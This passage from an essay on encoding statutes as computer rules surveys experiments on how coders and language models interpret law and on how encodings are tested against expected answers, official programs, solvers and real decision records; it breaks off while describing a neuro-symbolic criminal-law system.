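None of these comparisons measured how often differences between encodings lead to different decisions. An American experiment did, using speed limits, a law that looks simple. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed and the speed limits, and each wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) summarises the talk the researchers gave on the experiment at a Stanford conference in April 2013.

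According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. Some students were told to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

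Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. Much of the spread arises because speed limits don't specify how many offences a driver commits by speeding continuously. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver exceeds the limit by two miles per hour for a minute. A program issues sixty tickets if it treats each reading as an offence, one if it treats the minute as a single offence, and none if it tolerates small excesses. Police officers with speed guns rarely face this question, because they don't measure a car every second. Small excesses also aren't always the driver's fault. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it.

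The spread overstates how much people disagree when they have the same instructions, because the groups had different ones. None of the programmers had legal training, either. But they all started from the same numerical data, so nearly all of the variation came from how they turned the law into rules, not from how they classified the facts. The programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except for one who would agree if she could write in an exception for herself.

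The researchers recommended that an organisation set standards for such systems and that the code be open to inspection. A detailed specification would reduce the variation, but whoever writes it has to decide what counts as one offence.

### Fifteen bankruptcy tools

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working with a law student helps programmers without legal training make these choices better. The study recruited 19 computer scientists, mostly students, and six law students in their second or third year. Five of the computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student, which made fifteen teams. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asks users about their debts and tells them how part of the US Bankruptcy Code applies. All the teams finished in under four and a half hours.

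Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's debts, but the excerpt lists some that survive. These are debts from fraud or embezzlement, child support or alimony debts, and education debts that would not cause "undue hardship" to repay. Courts agree that each debt needs separate treatment, so a correct tool has to advise on every type of debt a user has.

Only two of the fifteen tools did so. One came from the nine teams without a law student, and the other from the six teams that had one. The numbers are too small to show whether law students reduce errors, but having one on the team clearly didn't prevent them.

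One common fault was to end the tool at the first "yes". Three types of debt can occur in eight combinations, and such a tool gives complete advice only for the four in which the user has at most one type. Several teams made the stranger mistake of thinking that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant remarked that this didn't seem right but was what the text appeared to say.

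In the mixed teams, the law students who discussed the provisions mostly understood them, and the errors arose in turning the provisions into code. The law students wrote outlines or flowcharts that left gaps, such as what to do when a user has two types of debt, and the programmers guessed how to fill them. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked the programmer to explain the files, kept returning to the statute with the programmer, and finally wrote the design in a form close to program code.

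On "undue hardship", legal knowledge changed the kind of error. None of the nine computer science teams recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six simply asked users whether it applied to them, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception altogether. The law students knew that most federal courts apply a three-part test from a case called Brunner, under which debtors must show that:

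- they could not maintain a minimal standard of living if they had to repay;
- this is likely to last for much of the repayment period;
- they have made good faith efforts to repay.

Five of the six mixed teams turned the courts' tests into stricter, more precise ones that they thought a program could apply. Many replaced the "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

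The participants did not notice the mistakes in their tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put theirs on a website that gives legal advice. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the law students, would have let court clerks use theirs to decide cases.

Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to legal hackathons and small nonprofit projects and warn against applying the results to companies with long timelines and experienced staff.

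### Few errors and few matching rules

The 6% error rate in Italy measures wrongly coded scenarios, while the 1% match between rules in Australia measures rules with the same text, so the two figures don't conflict. Suppose one coder writes a single atom for "loss or damage" and another writes separate atoms for loss and damage. Their rules share no text, but they give the same answer in every case if the users of both enter the facts correctly. Two coders who misread the law in the same way could also write identical rules that give a wrong answer.

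The Italian coders had also trained together and corrected one another's work, and jurists in the same experiment chose the expected outcomes. A low error rate under those conditions shows that people who share a reading can apply it consistently, but not that a different group would arrive at the same reading.

Ideally, we would know how often independent encodings of the same law give different answers to the same cases. The speeding experiment comes closest to measuring this, but it covers only one rule and one journey. For encodings like the Australian ones, someone would first have to match one coder's atoms with another's. A solver could then search for cases where the encodings give different answers. Until then, low textual similarity mainly shows that merging several coders' work will be laborious and that reviewers can't find differences in meaning just by comparing files.

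### Who chooses the reading

In the Australian financial services project, three legally trained coders first encoded the Act as literally as they could and listed every provision that a literal reading did not settle. Academics and coders then gathered other material that might help. The software company Realta Logic decided how to resolve each ambiguity, and the coders wrote its decisions into the encoding. Burdon and colleagues explain that the company relied largely on the regulator's published guide and on its experience of what businesses need from automated compliance.

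This is a reasonable way to produce code that a firm can use, because there were no court decisions on the Act to follow and the guide indicates how the regulator will enforce it. But Australian courts have held that such guidance has no legal effect, so where the Act is hard to interpret, the encoding reflects a company's understanding of the regulator's view. Burdon and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish between reading the words literally, in their legal context as courts do, and in light of regulatory policy. They conclude that coders need all three readings and should record which they used.

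In other systems the coders do not disclose the choice. At the 2013 conference the law professor Harry Surden cited TurboTax, a program that Americans use to prepare tax returns. It contains many judgements about tax law that, according to Robohub's summary, the tax authority accepts more or less without question. Escher and colleagues cite a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that does not appear in the legal texts. The choice in Catala's version of section 121 was defensible, unlike Colorado's question, but a reader of the published code could not tell that the coders had made it.

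### Does an encoding close what the statute leaves open?

A more basic criticism is that even complete agreement among coders would not make their encoding the law. Laurence Diver, a researcher with COHUBICOL, makes this argument in the chapter *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. Like Morris, he regards an encoding as one interpretation of a statute. He accepts that everybody interprets law, that lawyers often do it wrongly, and that written rules also influence behaviour, but he thinks code differs in its timing. People who read a written rule can consider the case, and notice a problem or object, before they act. Coders interpret the rule before any case arises and reduce future cases to variables they chose in advance. When the program runs, their interpretation takes effect immediately, often on people who don't know that another one existed.

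The mixed bankruptcy teams are a good example. "Undue hardship" lets a judge consider circumstances that Congress did not foresee. Once a law student had replaced part of the test with the poverty line, somebody slightly above it would get a negative answer without any warning that a court might disagree. Diver also worries that readers may mistake code that looks like ordinary English for the law itself, and suggests that encodings should perhaps emphasise their technical character. That suggestion conflicts with the aim of Logical English. If both are right, the safest course may be readable rules with a prominent statement of who wrote them and what authority they have.

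Government offices have long decided in advance how to read the law, in manuals that officials follow and claimants never see, and a published encoding can at least be inspected. This is a fair reply to the complaint that coding interprets the law. It doesn't resolve the complaint that coding does so before cases arise, because an official with a manual can still hesitate over an unusual case.

Witt and colleagues respond more constructively with a procedure they call legal alignment. Coders read the provision, then the rest of the Act and permitted outside material such as court decisions, and then consider the purpose of the legislation. If the meaning is still unclear, they apply the courts' established presumptions about how to read statutes. They then return to the text, write rules and test them against cases. An easy provision, such as the Act's definition of "Parliament", does not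 need every step. The procedure would have helped some of the bankruptcy teams, because looking up how courts read "undue hardship" in bankruptcy cases would have kept them from using a definition from disability law.

Alignment reduces mistakes but doesn't make an encoding authoritative, and Witt and colleagues explicitly don't claim that an aligned encoding is legally correct. Australian courts may only decide actual disputes, so a team can't ask one to approve its encoding in advance. A later case may also change the accepted reading. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* concludes that in some jurisdictions there can be no true standard for scoring encodings. Witt and colleagues had only begun to test their own rules against court decisions, so no one has yet measured how much the procedure improves them.

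Their coders flagged terms that research cannot settle. The copyright exception for news reporting depends on whether a use is for "reporting news". One coder kept this as a single atom and put an asterisk in its description, with a note that a person must decide and should consult the case law. They treated "sufficient acknowledgement" and similar phrases the same way. They also suggest cautious names, such as `potentialCopyrightInfringement`, so that the output does not contain a conclusion that only a court can reach. A flagged term stays unresolved in the encoding, so the program's answer explicitly depends on a person's judgement.

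Diver objects that this solution gives too much power to the coders, who decide both what the rules mean and where people may depart from them. The bankruptcy experiment supports him, since teams that did not recognise "undue hardship" as ambiguous would not have flagged it. The Australian coders, who had legal training and a shared convention, flagged many such terms. But their method also has a practical weakness, which Witt and colleagues acknowledge when they call for something more robust. The asterisk is part of a description written for human readers, so Turnip will accept "true" for the atom from anyone, even if they have not looked at any cases.

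## How can an encoding be checked against the law?

French family benefits have an income cap, but article L755-12 of the Social Security Code lifts it for families with one child in the overseas territories. OpenFisca, an open-source encoding of French taxes and benefits, used to omit this exception. A proof trace for one of those families would have shown the cap, the family's income and the arithmetic accurately, but the amount would still have been wrong. The family could have found the mistake only by knowing about L755-12, which the trace would not have mentioned.

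A clear explanation of a wrong decision does not help unless somebody also checks the rules. Checking them means comparing the encoding with an outside source, such as a lawyer's expected answer, an official program, another encoding or a record of past decisions. The comparison can reveal a misreading of the law only if the outside source does not contain the same one.

### Scenarios with expected answers

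The Italian coders tested their rules on short cases whose outcomes jurists had worked out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a more systematic version, in which legal experts write tests that the rules must pass. Each test pairs an applicant's data with the outcome that a given section should produce: eligible, ineligible or undetermined. Some tests cover ordinary cases and others chains of exceptions. When somebody revises a rule, the software runs every test again, so it can catch a correction that breaks something else. The paper acknowledges that the tests are only as comprehensive as the scenarios the experts define.

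*AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods* (Padhye, 2024) suggests two ways to tell whether a set of scenarios is good enough. The first is coverage, the share of the rules that at least one scenario uses. The second, mutation testing, is more demanding. The coder deliberately puts an error into a rule and checks whether any scenario now fails. If none does, the set needs another scenario.

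The traffic light rules show why coverage is not enough. Suppose a coder has written two scenarios, one in which a driver without a sign must not turn and one in which the sign lifts the prohibition. Together they use both `ban` and `allow`, so coverage is complete. If the coder then deletes the statement `allow > ban`, the program still proves the prohibition without a sign and still fails to prove it with one, so both scenarios pass. Only a third scenario, which tests whether the sign gives the driver express permission, would reveal the error.

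Padhye tried the idea on US tax law with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model. A taxpayer can claim an extra deduction for a spouse aged 65 or over only if the taxpayer could also claim an exemption for that spouse. Padhye asked the model to imagine the rule without the exemption condition and write a case that the two versions would decide differently. It invented a couple, Ellie and Frank, who file separately. Frank is over 65 and has his own income, so Ellie can claim the deduction for him only under the rule without the condition.

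Software can also generate thousands of scenarios. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program on one set of facts, then uses a solver to find facts that would lead the program down a different path. For the French housing benefits program, which is 19,655 lines long including the text of the law, it produced 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time. The tool can detect some faults without being given the right answer, such as division by zero, a situation that no rule covers, or conflicting rules. It could not have detected the missing overseas exception, because the program still returns an answer for those families by applying the general cap.

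Somebody has to supply the correct result for each test case. At one minute per case, a lawyer would need more than 3,000 hours for those tests. Software engineers call the difficulty of getting correct results the oracle problem. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes finding the right answer for an individual taxpayer as slow, expensive and error-prone.

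One of Padhye's own answers illustrates the last point. It gives a married couple's basic standard deduction for 2025, calculated from hypothetical inflation figures, as $30,000. Under those figures, the base amount of $12,000 per person increases by 24.81%, or about $2,977. But the statutory text in the article's appendix requires rounding the increase down to a multiple of $50, which makes it $2,950. Each spouse's share is then $14,950 and the couple's deduction is $29,900, so a test that used the published answer would reject a correct program.

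Scenarios are also more useful when testers run them through the whole system, not only the rules. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of free tax programs for 2005 by Nina Olson, the US National Taxpayer Advocate. She invented four taxpayers, some of whom qualified for relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several programs never asked about the relief, so those taxpayers would have missed it however well the rules were written.

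### Official tests and simulators

An encoding can be checked against the tests and results of an authority that already applies the law by computer. France's tax authority calculates income tax with about 92,000 lines of rules in M, a language it designed in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) presents Mlang, a new program that translates these rules into code a computer can run. The team took over a year to work out what M's instructions mean, partly because M treats boxes that a taxpayer leaves blank in an odd way. At first they typed cases by hand into the authority's online simulator and compared results. Later the authority let them read its unpublished code in its offices, as long as they took nothing away.

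The authority's lawyers write test households by hand every year and keep them private. The team obtained 476 usable ones, and Mlang matched the expected result on all of them. The tests are sensitive to small faults, since some results became wrong when the team changed how the program rounds numbers.

But the official tests covered a limited variety of households, and many described situations from earlier years that the current rules reject. The authority did not share its tests for tax that it adjusts after an audit. To widen the range, the team randomly changed existing tests and obtained 1,267 valid new ones, but these covered few new situations. A more sophisticated search for inputs that reached new parts of the code produced about 30,000 tests. The team reduced these to 275, which exercised calculations that no official test had reached and revealed a few bugs in Mlang.

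Mlang runs the authority's own rules, so its perfect score shows that the new software computes the same tax as the old, but not that the 92,000 lines state French tax law correctly. If the authority has misread the conditions of a tax credit, its rules and its tests probably contain the same mistake. This hardly matters to a taxpayer who wants to reproduce an official bill, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to contest it.

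A program already written from the statute gives a better check. *Catala* describes an encoding of the family benefits, based on 27 articles and various executive orders, whose results matched those of the government's online simulator. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code, 365 lines in the OpenFisca project, and noticed that article L755-12 was missing. They reported the omission and OpenFisca corrected it. The comparison of results had missed the fault, presumably because none of the test cases was a one-child family overseas with an income above the cap. The team noticed it in the code because they had just encoded the same articles.

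When two programs differ, the official or established one is not always right. Bae also tested US tax rules written by language models against TAXSIM, a long-established research calculator. The rules followed the statute more closely than TAXSIM, which only approximates one of the statute's phase-outs. In interviews at a French administration, *Catala*'s designers also learned that budget restrictions reduce the number and quality of the test cases that lawyers write.

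### How the answer should change

Even when nobody knows the right answer for a taxpayer, it may be clear how the answer should change if one fact changes. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique, checks whether a program's answers change as expected. For example, if two people differ only in age, the one over 65 should not receive a smaller refund, because US law gives older people a larger deduction.

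Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote sixteen such relations with legal and tax experts and used them to test OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns. The stakes for its users are high, because US tax courts do not accept a software error as a defence against penalties. One relation concerns the earned income tax credit, which supports people on low and moderate incomes. In 2020 married couples who filed jointly could not receive it if their income exceeded $56,844. In simplified form, the relation is:

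```
x and y are joint returns with the same income, above $56,844
x claims the credit, y does not, and nothing else differs
    =>  refund(x) = refund(y)
```

A claim that the law does not allow should not change the refund. To test relations like this one, a program generated random pairs of returns for fifteen minutes at a time and looked for violations. The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver violated this relation in all 18,258 pairs because it accepted a couple's claim for a credit without checking their income. The 2018 and 2019 versions satisfied every relation that applied to them. The 2020 version violated seven of the sixteen relations and the 2021 version violated six, some in only a handful of cases where the tax was close to zero.

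Another failure in 2020 concerned married people filing separately, who could not receive the credit. In 2021 the law changed to let them receive it, so the software passed without any correction. The program still didn't check eligibility, but the law no longer required that check.

The same technique would have revealed the error in the Italian homicide encoding. Two killers who differ only in that one used poison should each receive a single penalty, but the printed rules give the poisoner both life imprisonment and the ordinary sentence. A coder could notice this without deciding which penalty is correct.

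These checks can't detect an error that affects both sides equally. If a program gave everybody $500 too little, every comparison between two taxpayers could still come out right. The relations are also readings of the law, and they can be wrong. Padhye asked Claude 3 Opus whether the standard deduction for a single person could ever fall from one year to the next between 2018 and 2025. The model answered that it could not, since the inflation adjustment only allows increases. Padhye then had the model calculate the deduction for random pairs of years and inflation figures, and it soon found a counterexample. If prices fell by 0.65%, the deduction would drop from $14,600 to $14,500. (With the rounding rule, the first figure should be $14,550, but the deduction falls either way.)

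The calculation here was right even though it violated the expected relation, because the statute keeps the deduction from falling below its base of $12,000 but lets it fall below last year's amount. A lawyer therefore needs to review a violated relation before anyone changes the code, and sometimes the legislature needs to consider it too.

### Comparing two encodings with a solver

Two teams that encode the same law separately can check each other's work, but comparing the text of their encodings is a poor way to do it, as the Australian copyright coders showed. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compare encodings by the cases they decide differently. They asked nine language models to encode ten provisions of European Union law, each with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a contract term is unfair. Each encoding is a tree with the legal conclusion at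 the top, connected to the conditions below by "and", "or" and their negations.

Their smallest example is a made-up provision on keeping personal data. An organisation may keep data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The provision then lists two circumstances, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, without stating whether one is enough or both must be present. Write b for the legal basis, p for the expired period and e for the request. One encoding treats either circumstance as enough, and the other requires both:

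```
either:  keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
both:    keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)
```

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Without a legal basis, neither encoding lets the organisation keep the data. With one, there are four possible cases:

| Period expired? | Erasure requested? | "Either" encoding | "Both" encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep |
| No | Yes | Delete | Keep |
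| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |

The encodings disagree when there is a legal basis and exactly one of the two circumstances holds (in symbols, b ∧ (p ⊕ e), where ⊕ means "one but not the other"). A person can find this by hand with three variables. For larger trees, Vernie and Grabmair use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula. When the solver finds a case of disagreement, a further step removes every fact that isn't needed to cause it. The procedure then excludes the remaining pattern and searches again until no case is left. A language model turns selected patterns into stories. In the story for the second row of the table, a hospital holds treatment records on a legal basis, the retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. A lawyer can then decide, without reading any logic, whether the hospital may keep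 the records.

Before the solver can run, somebody has to establish which conditions in the two trees mean the same thing. In the example, the "both" encoding also divides the erasure request into two channels through which a person can make it. The other encoding has no matching conditions, so the comparison treats the request as a single yes-or-no fact, and the solver would miss a disagreement about whether a spoken request counts. Vernie and Grabmair measure how much of the two trees the comparison includes and call this coverage, which is different from test coverage. Here the comparison includes all five concepts of one tree and five of the seven in the other, and the geometric mean of the two shares is about 0.85.

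The nine models produced 90 encodings, which form 360 pairs. Where coverage was below 0.2, 97% of the pairs were equivalent, but only because so little was left to disagree about. Vernie and Grabmair therefore set aside pairs below 0.4, which left 304. About half of these gave the same answer in every case. The rest had between one and 58,283 disagreement patterns. The correlation between coverage and the number of patterns was only 0.09, and just 42% of the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage were equivalent. The small example suggests why, since its two trees share nearly all their concepts, yet one "or" in place of an "and" changes the result in two of the four cases.

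The procedure also found an ambiguity in Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, among other traits. Its exceptions cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the generated story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. Four models' encodings allow the system because they treat law enforcement as a separate exception. Four prohibit it because they also require the data to be lawfully acquired, and the ninth has no corresponding condition. Vernie and Grabmair point out that legal commentators disagree about the same clause.

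When the models split evenly, a lawyer at least knows where to look. Agreement among a large majority would not have shown that they were right, since the models learned from much of the same text and may repeat the same mistakes. In another case, on unfair contract terms, comparing the encodings by Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 exposed an error in Kimi's. But both models had also mistaken one example of a non-negotiated term for the complete definition. The solver could not find this shared error because it reports only disagreements.

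The matching step is the weakest part. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the concepts, and it had also written the stories and was one of the nine models whose encodings were compared. Vernie and Grabmair chose it because its matches were the most consistent when they repeated the task, but a model can be consistently wrong. They inspected the matches and found most of them accurate, though some concepts were wrongly left unmatched. They did not measure how faithfully the stories represent the patterns. The same method could compare encodings by people from different organisations, whose mistakes are less likely to coincide, or encodings of a statute before and after an amendment.

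### Records of real decisions

An encoding can also be checked against a record of what officials or citizens actually did, which depends even less on the coder. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) does this for the Italian electoral law. The law allows at least three readings of how to distribute seats among territories, and the study ran all three on the votes of the 2022 general election. The encoding reproduced the official national result exactly and matched 389 of 391 members of the Chamber of Deputies by name. Replacing the reading that officials apply with one of the alternatives changes eight of the deputies elected.

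Both mismatches concern seats that the Chamber's own elections committee placed under formal investigation in July 2025. For one seat, the official record reports the decisive percentages in two inconsistent ways. For the other, the margin is within the uncertainty of the vote counts. In both cases the problem may be in the record rather than the encoding.

Bae's Korean study compares far more decisions, drawn from 10,901 annual reports in which 1,677 listed companies stated whether they counted as small or medium-sized for the 2015 to 2023 financial years. The large improvement from adding the transitional provision applies only to 2015–2017, when the provision was in force. Over all nine years, the provision raised agreement from 87.8% to 88.9%, and a further rule on repeated grace periods raised it to 89.1%.

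Average agreement also overstates how well the rule handles hard cases, because most companies are far above or far below the revenue ceiling and almost any version of the rule classifies them correctly. Among the 12% of reports in which revenue was within 20% of the ceiling, the complete rule agreed with only 77%. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements. About a third appeared to result from a requirement that the company be independent of larger groups, which the rule omits, and about a quarter from a grace period that the company had used up before the data begin. Missing facts are therefore a more likely explanation for most of the sample than a misreading of the law.

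The records also provide evidence about a disputed reading. Korean law gives a company that outgrows the limits three more years of its old status. Until 31 March 2018, the transitional provision separately protected companies that the 2015 reform would have excluded. It added that these companies "shall not be deemed" small or medium-sized under the grace rule. Bae read this as denying them a grace period altogether. On the alternative reading, they could not use the grace period while the protection lasted, but it could start when the protection ended. The readings give different answers for 189 reports from 78 companies. Bae's reading matched 130 and the alternative matched 59.

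This lean appeared only after Bae corrected the data; before that, the two readings were nearly tied. Software had extracted each company's status from the text of its report, and an audit found about 2% of the labels wrong. After correcting them, Bae read all 189 reports. Nineteen stated only "not applicable" and could not be decided, and the other 170 split 111 to 59. A second person, who did not know Bae's answers, split the same 170 reports 110 to 60. The result now looks stable, but a few labelling mistakes can matter a lot when a legal question depends on a small number of cases.

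Bae gives two reasons to take companies' reports seriously, although companies, unlike courts, cannot determine what the provision means. First, small and medium-sized status brings tax and financing benefits, so a company that reports having lost it does so against its own interest. Second, the ministry that interprets legislation regards the status as following from the statutory requirements, so a company can't simply decline it. The companies whose reports fit the alternative reading had mostly copied the sentence word for word from earlier years, so they may not have reconsidered the question.

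Records are a weaker test of a rule if they were also used to write it. Bae chose the earlier of two possible start dates for the ordinary grace period after seeing that it matched 280 of the 370 reports on which the two dates differed. To check this choice, Bae randomly divided the companies into halves 1,000 times, each time using one half to choose the date and the other to test it. Bae chose the earlier date every time. The rule therefore does not fit only particular companies, but it may still fit a mistake most companies share.

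The choice of answer key can also change a method's score. Bae had a language model write rules from different selections of Korean provisions. Rules from the fullest automatic selection scored 2.1 percentage points higher than rules from a fixed list of articles when compared with the hand-written rule, but only 0.6 points higher when compared with the companies' reports. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a program that copies the hand-written rule more faithfully also copies its errors. A team that checks an encoding only against its own reading of the law will count those errors as correct.

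Some records show that a rule should not be encoded at all. Bae also compared encodings with 7,845 decisions by German health insurers on whether hospitals performed enough of a procedure to continue offering it. Insurers could still allow a hospital below the minimum to continue, depending on whether there were "justified substantial doubts" about its expected numbers. Over four years, the share of these hospitals that received permission rose from 34% to 64%, a change that a program applying only the numerical threshold could not reproduce.

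Past decisions may also be unlawful, even when officials and courts agree on them. The Korean Supreme Court once held that an old transitional provision in a tax act had survived a complete revision of the act. In 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled this reading unconstitutional. If tax offices had followed the Supreme Court in the meantime, an encoding that matched their decisions perfectly would have applied the unconstitutional reading.

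No court or ministry has yet ruled on the grace period question. A practising lawyer who reviewed Bae's reading agreed with it but recommended presenting the alternative reading too. An explanation to the affected companies would then include both the reading that denied them the grace period and the one that would have granted it.

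## Can language models write and apply the rules, and what becomes of the explanation?

In 2025 Cristani and colleagues wrote that attempts to translate law into rules automatically had been disappointing. The same year one of them, Governatori, co-wrote a study in which language models encoded part of an Australian consumer code about as well as an older method that needed close manual supervision. Researchers have since used models in three ways. A model can write the rules, classify the facts of a case so that a conventional program can apply the rules, or read the statute and decide the case without formal rules. Each use leaves a different part of the decision in a form that a person can check.

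### A model writes the rules

Horner and colleagues used the complaint-handling clauses of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Some articles of the code run to four or five pages, so they used the model DeepSeek-R1 to cut the text into short passages. They then prompted a model to define the atoms in each passage, work out the if-then structure, identify what is obligatory, permitted or prohibited, and write the rules in DDL, in that order. The prompt contained three worked examples. They tested eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on 22 passages, for which experts had written 52 rules with 69 atoms.

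OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, of which 36 (63%) meant the same as an expert's rule, and it found 69% of the experts' rules. After the team trained GPT-4o on 44 other passages from the code, it wrote 45 rules, of which 36 (80%) matched, again covering 69% of the experts' rules. Every atom had the right label as an obligation, permission or prohibition. The older method had matched 59% of its rules and covered 67% of the experts' rules, but its designers counted only 36 expert rules in the same clauses, so the comparison is rough.

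Some of the mismatches came from the experts' omissions. The code requires a supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints if the consumer objects to the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The experts encoded only the objection, so models that also encoded the request for urgency lost marks.

Other faults would change decisions. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. One generated encoding, with names shortened here, was:

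```
complaint & consent             =>  [P] close_complaint
complaint & complied_clause_c   =>  [P] close_complaint
complaint & complied_clause_d   =>  [P] close_complaint
complaint & complied_clause_e   =>  [P] close_complaint
```

Each rule is correct, but the general prohibition on closing complaints is missing. Suppose a supplier closes a complaint without consent and without following any of the three clauses. The program discards all four permissions. Because no rule prohibits closing, it cannot prove a violation, and the closure counts as weakly permitted. A trace would record all of this accurately. To account for such gaps, Horner and colleagues halve the mark for any passage that the rules cover incompletely.

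Restoring the prohibition exposes two more problems. First, the models wrote atoms for compliance with the other clauses but did not use them when they encoded those clauses. No rule therefore concludes that a supplier has complied with clause (c), and the encoding would still forbid a supplier that had complied from closing the complaint unless somebody entered its compliance by hand. When the team gave the models a list of existing atoms, they reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. Second, the pipeline produced no superiority relation, because the test clauses rarely needed one. If the consumer consented, the prohibition and the permission would therefore block each other, as they did for the driver whose sign the coder had not ranked.

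Matching rules one by one does not show how often a generated encoding would decide a case differently from the official one. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, measured this using 95 decision models from a Dutch government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. Each model is a network of tables that turns a user's answers into a result, such as "permit required". GPT-5.1 wrote new versions from the legal text. For 58 of the models, Graus ran the official and generated versions on every combination of answers, 13,080 in all. The two versions gave the same result for 51% to 53% of the combinations, averaged over the models.

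GPT-5.1 had received the list of questions and possible results from the official version, so people had already decided which facts matter. In other respects the test was strict. The average gives rare combinations of answers the same weight as common ones, and Graus had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Many of the official models in one group always return the same result, and leaving these out raises agreement in that group from 43% to 57%. Performance also varied between attempts. When only the best of five is counted, 19 of the 58 generated versions agreed with the official one in every case, and 29 agreed in at least 90% of cases. But without an official version to compare against, nobody would know which of the five to keep.

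A reviewer who judged versions only by their structure would often choose badly. GPT-5.1's version of the rules on wind turbine noise closely resembled the official one, but the two gave the same yes-or-no answer in only 30% of cases, which is worse than chance. Its version of the rules on alarm systems looked very different because it left out tables that only pass an answer along, but it agreed with the official version in every case.

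Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had language models encode parts of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and check the results. They did not name the models. One model drafted a scenario, its facts and a set of rules. Four others marked the scenario, format, logic and legal content, one each, out of 100, and the draft was revised until the average reached 70. This is a weak check on legal content, since a draft with zero for legal content and full marks for the rest would pass with an average of 75. Of the 400 drafts that passed, human annotators selected 120 clear ones and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed the sorting. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many were bad, so their study gives no error rate.

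The models did well when the law lists definite conditions, such as those for a customer's right to take their data to a competing fitness app. Most failures came from how the models had abstracted the situation. In one scenario a German manufacturer, SteelForm, makes its machine operators take part in health monitoring. An outside medical provider examines them and tells the company who is fit to work. SteelForm then asks for the underlying data, including anxiety scores and medication, for its HR department. The GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, and Article 9(2)(h) makes an exception for occupational medicine under the responsibility of health professionals. Simplified, the models' rule and a better one look like this:

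```
Generated:
    health_data & occupational_medicine
        =>  processing_permitted

Per organisation x:
    health_data(x) & occupational_medicine(x) & health_professional(x)
        =>  processing_permitted(x)
```

The generated rule treats the monitoring programme as a single activity. Both of the rule's conditions hold, because the programme involves health data and the provider is practising occupational medicine. The software therefore concludes that the processing is permitted, including storage by HR. The explanation cites a real exception, and the conclusion follows from the rule. Under the better rule, the provider meets all three conditions but SteelForm's HR department does not, and the employees have not given the explicit consent that might otherwise have allowed HR to store the data.

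The record of this decision accurately shows the inference step. It also shows the rule, so an employee who thought to ask "permitted for whom?" could see that the rule doesn't distinguish between organisations. But it doesn't show that anyone chose to drop this distinction, and the model's reasons for dropping it are not readable. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that automatic checks cannot reliably detect such errors.

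In another scenario, the models made proof of identity a condition of a customer's right to her data. The program would report that a customer whose identity is unconfirmed has no such right, although she does have it and the company only has to check who she is before sending anything.

### A model classifies the facts and a solver applies the rules

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a trained model with explicit rules and a reasoner. Usually, the model reads the description of the case and the reasoner draws the conclusion. *Which Changes Matter* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents LexGuard, a neuro-symbolic system for Chinese criminal law that uses GPT-5.2. One copy of the model reads the case as a prosecutor would and another as a defence lawyer would. Each lists facts with their supporting passages and proposes articles that might apply. The system looks up the formal rules for those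 articles and matches the facts to their conditions. Then Z3, a solver that can handle numbers as well as true and false values, checks which articles and clauses are satisfied.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule format with an article that has two clauses. The ordinary clause covers intentional acts that cause minor harm and carries up to 36 months in prison. The clause for serious circumstances carries more than 36 and up to 120 months. If a judgment describes a fight that left the victim badly injured, the decision would go roughly as follows.

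1. GPT-5.2 records that the suspect acted intentionally, that the act caused the injury, and that the injury was serious.
2. Z3 rejects the ordinary clause, since the harm is not minor.
3. Z3 accepts the clause for serious circumstances and returns its range of 37 to 120 months.
4. GPT-5.2 gives a final judgment with a sentence from that range.

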